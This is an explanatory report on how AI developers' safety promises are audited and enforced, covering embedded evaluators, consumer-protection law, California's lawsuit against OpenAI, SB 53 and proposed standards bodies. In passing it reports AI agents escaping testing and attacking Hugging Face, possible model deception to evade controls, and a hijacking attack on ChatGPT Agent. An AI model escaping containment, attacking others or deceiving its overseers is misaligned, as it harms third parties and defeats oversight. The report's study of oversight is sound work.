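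Anthropic announced its terms a week later. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged documents or some details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

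These terms are much better than METR's earlier ones. For an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR relied on interviews with key employees, written answers, and internal documents that Anthropic chose to share (METR, 2025). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged whether Anthropic's redactions were justified (METR, 2026). Both times, METR mostly assessed a case that Anthropic had prepared. An embedded team can look for problems that the firm left out.

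METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after that review. This arrangement is a reasonable way to build trust with a new evaluator, but it also gives SecureBio a reason not to upset Anthropic.

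OpenAI signed agreements with four bodies on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
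- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults.

Goodfire is closer to a technical consultant than an auditor because the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

Under its published terms, Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will write two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also make an employee's warning hard to publish.

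The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the company has not met Altman's pledge of employee-level access, because each evaluator gets only the access its task requires. That criticism seems right given the pledge's wording. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the pledge.

The terms do improve on those of a pilot at OpenAI that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher, and both had escorts on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions. The summary still criticised OpenAI's monitoring, so evaluators a firm has chosen can publish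 unwelcome findings, but outsiders can't tell how much more critical the full report was.

OpenAI also edited an outside report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The company changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, although the researchers said their main conclusions remained intact. More than 200 researchers have since signed an open letter calling for independent reviews, broad access and protection from retaliation by the firms.

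Government testers avoid the problem of auditors being paid by the firms they audit. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The agreement was voluntary, so OpenAI still decided whether to let the testers in.

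### Auditors under the accord

The White House's December statement set a deadline for hiring auditors but did not name any. OpenAI has come closest to naming its own, saying that its four agreements "support" its commitments under the accord, which allows either an auditor or an evaluator. Apollo's and METR's work fits the accord's third layer well, because both will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards or monitoring detect what they should.

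Eastland reports that, before the accord, administration officials were sceptical of the bodies most likely to do this work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. These officials worried that evaluators would be too harsh, whereas critics of the firms worry that they will be too lenient, and both groups have few ways to check.

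Evaluators also have few staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams. Bank examiners also work for a regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

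*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. The paper describes this as the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026. At the next level, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on company statements and consider the whole organisation. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

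A published grade would show whether a signatory's external audit was a brief review or a deep investigation. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes beyond the lowest level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contracts that prevent firms from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. Employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce are among the paper's many contributors. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for audits.

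### How these arrangements compare with Gujarat's

| Feature | Gujarat's new arrangement | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four evaluators | The accord's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI | The firm |
| Central pool for fees | Yes | No | No | No |
| Repeat checks | A random 20% of readings | None announced | None announced | None |
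| Bonus for accuracy | In the second year | None announced | None announced | None |
| Access | Three visits a year to take readings | Similar to internal risk staff | What each assessment needs | Unspecified |
| Who sees the results | The plant and the regulator | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions | A committee of the firm's board |
| Binding limit behind the audit | Legal pollution limits | None in the agreement | None in the agreement | None |

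Neither firm has announced any of the four changes that the Gujarat researchers made. Anthropic requires that an evaluator hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. That removes an obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. The Gujarat result is a reason not to rely on an auditor's good character, because the same audit firms were more truthful under one set of rules than under another.

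The AI arrangements are better than the Gujarat audits on access and publication. A METR employee at Anthropic sees far more than a Gujarati auditor who visited a plant for three days a year, and outside experts can criticise a public report. Publication may partly make up for the lack of repeat checks, provided that redactions don't remove the evidence behind the conclusions.

AI firms could copy the repeat checks too. A developer could save the version of a model that one evaluator tested and let a second evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests without warning. The developer would need the saved copy because, as Brundage and colleagues note, changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Repeat checks would expose evaluators who were too harsh as well as those who were too lenient, so they might reassure both groups of critics. They would work less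 well for judgements about a firm's management or safety culture, which a second team can't simply measure again.

The lack of a binding limit is harder to fix by redesigning the audit. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if a truthful report would cost them more than cutting pollution. Under the accord, a firm loses nothing from a truthful report unless the board acts on it, or someone publishes it and customers, investors or officials respond. Better auditors would probably make the firms' safety claims more accurate. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether they would also make the models safer, because its plants faced a regulator that could cut off their power.

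### When an auditor has only a few clients

An auditor in Gujarat that lost one plant could find another among hundreds, but an auditor of frontier AI firms has very few possible clients. If all clients paid equal fees, losing one would reduce an auditor's income by about 3% if it had 30 clients and by 25% if it had four. The remaining three might also hesitate to hire an auditor that had just embarrassed a competitor.

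Credit ratings show how this pressure can work. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

A non-profit funded mainly by donations can survive without a developer's fees, but it can't study unreleased models without the developer's permission. Losing access could therefore damage an evaluator such as METR as much as losing income damages a commercial auditor. A central pool of money wouldn't solve this problem if each developer could still refuse access.

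Some measures against leaks would make evaluators more dependent on the firms they evaluate. The firms and evaluators have discussed barring staff embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If such a rule covered whole organisations, each evaluator could have only one client at a time. Anthropic uses a narrower safeguard, separating METR's embedded team even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This lets METR work at OpenAI too, so it would still have a client if one firm shut it out.

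Auditors can also be in a stronger position when there are few of them. A well-known evaluator has a reputation to protect, and a developer that dismissed METR after a critical report would have trouble finding an equally credible replacement. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to do good work, even when clients hire them. But they cite recent American history as evidence that this isn't enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

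Random assignment would be difficult with so few auditors, particularly since they specialise. SecureBio, for example, can't replace a team that studies deception by models. An auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in complex fields should last longer than a year. But long assignments may make audits less strict, since returning teams in the factory studies recorded fewer violations. A compromise would be to give each auditor a fixed term that the developer can't shorten, then switch to a different auditor. The developer could still cut the auditor's access during the term, unless a law or an enforceable contract prevented it.

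## Laws that can hold a firm to its own words

A promise that sets no penalty can still cost a firm money if a law covers it. American consumer law forbids firms to mislead their customers, including with false claims about a voluntary standard. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have gone further, with laws that place safety duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

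### When a broken promise is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show to prove deception. A firm must have said, left out or done something likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the firm meant to deceive.

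Signatories of the White House accord promised to have an outside auditor under contract by 31 December 2026. Suppose one of them repeats that promise on the page where it sells its model to hospitals, misses the date and leaves the page up. The case against the firm would be strong because a hospital would reasonably take the promise literally, the FTC presumes that such an express claim matters to buyers, and the firm either has a signed contract or doesn't.

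A legal case against a firm would be weaker if the firm had never repeated the promise to customers. The White House announced the deadline, and the firm could argue that its own sales material never mentioned an auditor. A firm that corrected its page on 1 January would also be much safer legally than one that said nothing.

A promise of "robust internal controls" is harder to enforce. Almost every firm has some controls, and courts may treat "robust" as puffery, the praise sellers routinely give their own goods, rather than as a factual claim. But vague wording doesn't always protect a firm. In 2010 the FTC accused Twitter of deceiving users with a general assurance that it protected their information. Hackers had taken administrative control of the service, in one case by guessing a weak password, so the FTC could point to ordinary precautions that Twitter had failed to take. Against an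 AI developer, the FTC would need similar evidence, such as internal warnings that the controls were failing.

Under section 5, the FTC generally can't fine a firm for a first offence, even if it proves deception. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and can seek a fine if the firm breaks it. Twitter paid nothing when it settled the 2010 case, but it paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking the order.

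### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor, an arrangement between the United States and the European Union that ran from 2000 to 2015, was the longest test of deception law on a self-certified standard. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate privacy protection, and the United States had no general privacy law. Under Safe Harbor, an American firm could receive the data if it declared every year to the Commerce Department that it followed seven principles, which included telling people how it would use their data and letting them see what it held. The firm also had to publish its commitment and provide an independent way to settle complaints, but it could verify its own compliance. The FTC could treat a false claim of compliance as deceptive.

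For his 2008 study *The US Safe Harbor – Fact or Fiction?*, Chris Connolly of the consultancy Galexia checked Safe Harbor's public membership list. It had 1,597 entries, but only 1,109 remained after he removed duplicates and organisations that were no longer current. Only 348 of those, about 31%, met even the basic requirements on enforcement and complaints. He also found 206 organisations that falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

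Connolly's review, like the AI scorecards, relied on what organisations published. A firm that handled data carefully could still fail because it hadn't named an affordable complaints service. The false claims of membership are harder to excuse, since a firm should know whether it has renewed a certificate.

The FTC brought no Safe Harbor case until 2009, nine years after the arrangement began. It brought seven that year, all for false claims of membership, and then brought cases against Google, Facebook and Myspace in 2011 and 2012. In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance led European officials to re-examine Safe Harbor, and they criticised its enforcement. The FTC brought 29 more cases over the next two years, for a total of 39.

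Most of these cases needed little investigation, because officials could compare a firm's website with the Commerce Department's list. But the FTC accused Google, Facebook and Myspace of breaking the privacy principles themselves. In this programme, then, the regulator looked hardest at the conduct of large platforms, which is some evidence that dominance doesn't protect a firm from enforcement. All three settled without a fine but accepted 20-year orders. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking its order, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, about 9% of its revenue the year before. Both penalties concerned privacy promises other than Safe Harbor, so they only show the force of the orders.

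The EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015, mainly because American intelligence agencies had access to Europeans' data. The court allowed self-certification in principle, but said such a system needs effective ways to detect and supervise breaches. Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, and the court struck it down in 2020, again largely over surveillance. The Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. Both successors kept self-certification.

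If a signatory of the accord falsely claimed to have an auditor, it would resemble a firm with a lapsed Safe Harbor certificate, and the FTC could establish the facts quickly. A dispute over whether the firm's controls work would be more like the Google case. But Google had exposed some users' email contacts through a public social network, so they could see the problem themselves. Customers of an AI developer can't see a control fail inside its test environment.

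### The federal investigation and California's lawsuit

The FTC began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency confirmed the investigation on 30 September, the day after the accord was signed. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that a senior official said the investigation concerned possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers.

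In October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source, reports that the subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing material. Investigators would need both kinds of material to compare what the firms told customers with what they did. The source also said that the FTC planned to seek testimony from the firms' top executives.

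The FTC may not bring a case. At the start of October it had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and the subpoenas suggest that it was still collecting evidence. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House task force that met the accord's signatories in December. He could use the investigation to press the signatories to keep their promises, or he might hesitate to embarrass firms whose pledge the president has celebrated.

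On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public with assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned of the attack itself from Hugging Face. The state is trying to use a specific failure to show that a general assurance was false, as the FTC did with Twitter.

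OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the allegations (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

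The lawsuit has two claims, and only one depends on what OpenAI said. The other is that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which the state could prove even if OpenAI had never promised anything. Winning on that claim alone would make careless testing more expensive but wouldn't make safety promises easier to enforce.

Under the unfair competition claim, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total for OpenAI would depend on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties were that large because the company had made the claims so many times. A court could count violations similarly if a company repeated a false safety assurance to millions of customers.

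A state can also extract a binding promise when a firm needs its approval. Bonta, one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Officials had unusual bargaining power over OpenAI because a non-profit controlled it, and they may never have the same chance with Google or Meta.

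Investors can also sue over a firm's statements, particularly if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. To win a securities fraud case, they must generally show that the firm knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something material, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts often reject claims based on general ideals. In 2017 an appeals court dismissed a case over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code because such codes are "inherently aspirational". But after an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, investors sued over the company's statements about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. Investors are therefore more likely to succeed over a false incident count than over a promise to develop AI responsibly. Any damages would cover only the investors' losses, not those of people injured in an accident.

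### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids some of the difficulty of proving deception because it makes following a safety framework a legal duty. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

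A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights, and the dangers of models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

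The law also forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer would have cared, so a false claim in a blog post or a letter to officials could break the law. A firm has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

Other parts make breaches easier to discover. A developer can't use a contract to stop employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks from reporting a violation to the attorney general, and it can't retaliate if they do. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. If nobody was hurt, the Hugging Face attack would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get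 around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

SB 53 addresses broken promises much better than weakened ones, because it lets developers change their promises. They must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, a requirement that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would easily meet.

An early dispute shows that compliance can still depend on how a firm words its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for hacking under its own framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests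 indicated this one could not. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that showed it didn't apply. A court could overrule OpenAI's interpretation, but only the attorney general can bring such a case. In his November complaint, he alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but the caption lists unfair competition and nuisance law, not SB 53. Unfair competition law covers unlawful practices, so California could use that claim to argue that OpenAI also broke another statute.

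### New York, Illinois and the size of the fines

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the act uses the same computing-power and revenue thresholds as California and also requires large developers to establish and publish safety protocols. Its main addition is that no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which it must renew at least every two years (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Although this resembles a licence, filing the statement only supplies information and doesn't prove that a model is safe.

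Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement that developers get an independent audit every year from 2028. That would fill a gap in the accord, which promises an external auditor but has no law behind that promise. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the effect will depend on who picks and pays the auditors, and on whether anyone checks their work.

The fines are small compared with the largest developers' revenue. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table compares these limits with the revenue of a firm that barely qualifies as a large developer and of Alphabet, Google's parent, which took in more than $400 billion in 2025. It also includes the EU's limit for developers of general-purpose models.

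| Law | Maximum fine | Share of a $500 million revenue | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | Less than 0.0003% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% | Less than 0.0008% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Over 3% | 3%, or more than $12 billion |

In the earlier worked example, keeping its promise would have cost a large firm in a race $500 million, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision, even if the fine were certain. A fixed limit on fines also has the least effect on the firms that dominate the market, such as Alphabet, which earns $1 million in less than 80 seconds.

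Both states had considered much higher limits, though even those would have been small for Alphabet. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by its legislature. New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

But the other costs of losing a case may exceed the fine. A public finding that a developer ignored its own framework could hurt its sales and help others sue it. Prosecutors could also find several violations in one episode, such as a breach of the framework, a false statement about it and a missing report. That might triple the fine, but the total would still be far below the value of an early release.

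### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary standard linked to binding duties under the AI Act. Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but they must follow the act if they sell a general-purpose model in the EU. It requires them to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

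The code's chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security describe one way to meet these duties. A signatory can point to the code when the European Commission asks how it complies. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies, and can expect more questions. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Three of the accord's five model developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, complaining that other parts would harm innovation, but it must still meet the act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Mistral signed after failing to keep its promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework.

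The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines only a year later. Developers also have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. It is therefore too early to judge enforcement by the number of fines. A case opened on the first possible day would have been four months old in early December 2026, and the Commission took two years to fine X, formerly Twitter, under the Digital Services Act. Until the Commission decides a case against one of the largest developers, it will remain unclear how willing it is to impose fines up to the 3% limit.

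### Whether enforcement makes firms promise less

Laws against deception penalise a gap between what a firm says and what it does. A firm can close that gap by behaving better or by saying less, and saying less is usually cheaper. A lawyer who reads about the California lawsuit might tell a developer to replace "constant monitoring" on its website with "appropriate measures". That change would reduce the developer's risk from prosecutors, but it would tell the public less without making them any safer.

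Some evidence supports this concern. The large platforms retreated from the EU's disinformation code as it was about to gain legal force. Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it gave other reasons and had begun to loosen the pledge before the law existed.

Vague promises can also lose a developer customers. A bank that wants a dependable model may prefer a developer that names its auditor to one that promises "appropriate oversight". This should discourage vagueness where customers care about the risk and can compare suppliers. It will do less for the promises that most need enforcement, which are those that protect people other than the customer.

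A law can set a minimum that a firm can't delete. SB 53 does this for the topics a framework must cover, so a large developer would break the law if it left out outside evaluators or weight security. The law also protects reasonable statements made in good faith, which gives an honest firm less reason to be vague. But it only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A framework could meet that requirement by saying that the firm consults outside evaluators when it considers this useful, which would commit the firm to almost nothing.

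The EU's minimum is stronger because the AI Act requires the developer to test its model and reduce serious risks, whatever it has promised. Meta refused the code, but those duties still apply to it. The Commission still has to decide how much testing and risk reduction is enough, and a developer with better information and more engineers than the Commission will often dispute its decision.

Minimum standards are also open to bargaining. Before SB 53 passed, legislators cut the fine, narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. These changes benefited the largest developers, whether or not they asked for them. A dominant firm can't rewrite a law as it can its own policy, but it can lobby legislators, who at least have to amend a bill in public and vote on it.

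## Proposals for enforcement and what each could do to a dominant firm

The laws described so far mostly punish a firm after it has broken a commitment. Several proposals would let someone step in earlier, and a hypothetical case helps to compare them. A week before the market leader releases a new model, an audit finds that the firm's safety controls don't work. The firm wants to go ahead anyway because a rival is about to launch. The comparison looks at who would learn of the audit, who could stop the release, and what penalty the firm would face for releasing the model anyway.

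Under the White House accord, the board committee would receive the report, but the firm wouldn't have to delay the release to fix the problem. The directors could also keep the audit private.

Newer pledges would change little. In November 2026 ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security and agreed to shut down their systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce the commitments. In December King Charles launched industry-backed principles under which developers share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The backers don't intend the principles to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

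### An industry body modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes a body that the industry would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee, with independent experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. Hassabis hoped to have it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

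Hassabis's plan has two stages. At first, developers of the most capable models would voluntarily share each one with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that developers would share models at least 30 days before release in the voluntary stage, but Hassabis wrote "up to", so a firm that shared its model only a week before release would still be following the plan.

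In the voluntary stage, the market leader could ignore a bad result. In the compulsory stage, the body could keep the model off the American market if its tests detected the fault. They might not, because Hassabis mainly describes tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, and a model could pass them all while the firm's system for monitoring it was broken. A check before release would also have come too late to prevent the July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing.

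Hassabis models his proposed AI standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, describes FINRA as a non-profit supervised by the SEC and funded by the firms it regulates. A broker that deals with the American public must generally belong to FINRA, which can inspect, fine and expel its members.

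Members have much less reason to overlook a breach by their largest firm when membership is compulsory than when it is voluntary. An expelled broker has to leave the business, and the other members can compete for its customers.

FINRA's record with large members is better evidence of what fines do than of what expulsion does. In 2021 it fined Robinhood, a popular share-trading app, $57 million for failings that included giving customers false information. The fine was FINRA's largest at the time and equal to about 6% of Robinhood's revenue the year before. Robinhood remained a member and went public the following month. Expelling a broker with millions of customers would have disrupted all of their accounts, and an AI standards body would face the same difficulty in expelling a firm whose model hospitals and banks rely on.

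Expulsion is also too slow for the hypothetical case. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a small broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expelling it without government review was probably unconstitutional. Such a review could easily take longer than a week. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan wouldn't depend on expulsion, because the model would stay off the market until it passed, so delay would hurt the firm rather than the regulator.

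### The planned Standards Authority

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on Hassabis's idea for a body of this kind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

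A news aggregator has since described the authority as already launched. The Information's original report and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describe only a plan, so the aggregator's claim is doubtful, at least until one of the three firms confirms it.

The fullest account of the authority's intended work comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's report. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and clarify how firms should carry out their earlier voluntary promises. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

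The founders originally wanted federal oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing it. According to 李, the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both men later signed the accord, so two of its six signatories had helped block a body that might have enforced a similar agreement.

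Without the government, the authority would lack the main sources of FINRA's power, because no law would make a developer join and no supervisor could step in if the authority was too lenient. Stan reports that the authority's enforcement powers remain unspecified. In the hypothetical case, it could perhaps withdraw a certificate or publish the failed audit, if its members gave it those powers. A market leader that helped found the authority would have a say in that decision.

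It could also be difficult to keep the authority independent. The working group's list of possible scientific advisers, not all of whom it had approached, included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both know the subject unusually well, but METR audits AI developers and OpenAI would be subject to the authority's rules, so either adviser would need to stay out of some decisions.

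Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Hassabis's plan with those of the other two leading executives. Dario Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, and Sam Altman wants an international forum led by the United States. Amodei's agency could block releases from its first day, so his proposal deals most clearly with the hypothetical case. Altman's forum would certify firms and countries and use access to models and markets as leverage. That might work better on a country that wants American models than on the American firm that makes them.

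### Verification bodies recognised by the state

Verification bodies employ private experts who work under state rules. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments should license private regulators and let them compete for AI firms as clients. Governments would set the results they wanted, and the regulators would work out how to achieve them. A regulator that was too lenient could lose its licence.

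California adopted part of this idea in September 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Senate Bill 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom has told state agencies to implement both laws quickly.

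These laws mainly concern the assessors. On 18 November Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts, including Hadfield, that would put more pressure on the developers. The state would set minimum standards for every AI company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency.

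The two signed laws apparently don't require independent testing, since there is a recommendation to make it compulsory. If so, the market leader could release its model without a certificate, and a certificate would matter only if somebody else required one. An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a reason to seek certification by offering them a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That defence would also have made it harder for people injured by a mistakenly certified model to win those lawsuits.

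The proposed shutdown power is stronger, but officials would have to decide whether a failed audit counts as an emergency if no one has been hurt yet. A firm with good lawyers would argue that it doesn't. The legislature could settle this by making a failed audit automatically delay the release, but it would first have to pass the recommendations into law.

A federal law would have similar powers over every American developer, but it would be hard to pass. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill could probably win the 60 votes needed to pass the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override a veto. After the November elections the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even a united party would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican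 representatives. Wiblin sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring firms to report incidents to Congress.

### A contract that others can enforce

Firms can also bind themselves without a new law. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands including H&M and the owner of Zara signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade unions. About 200 companies eventually joined, and the accord covered more than 1,600 factories.

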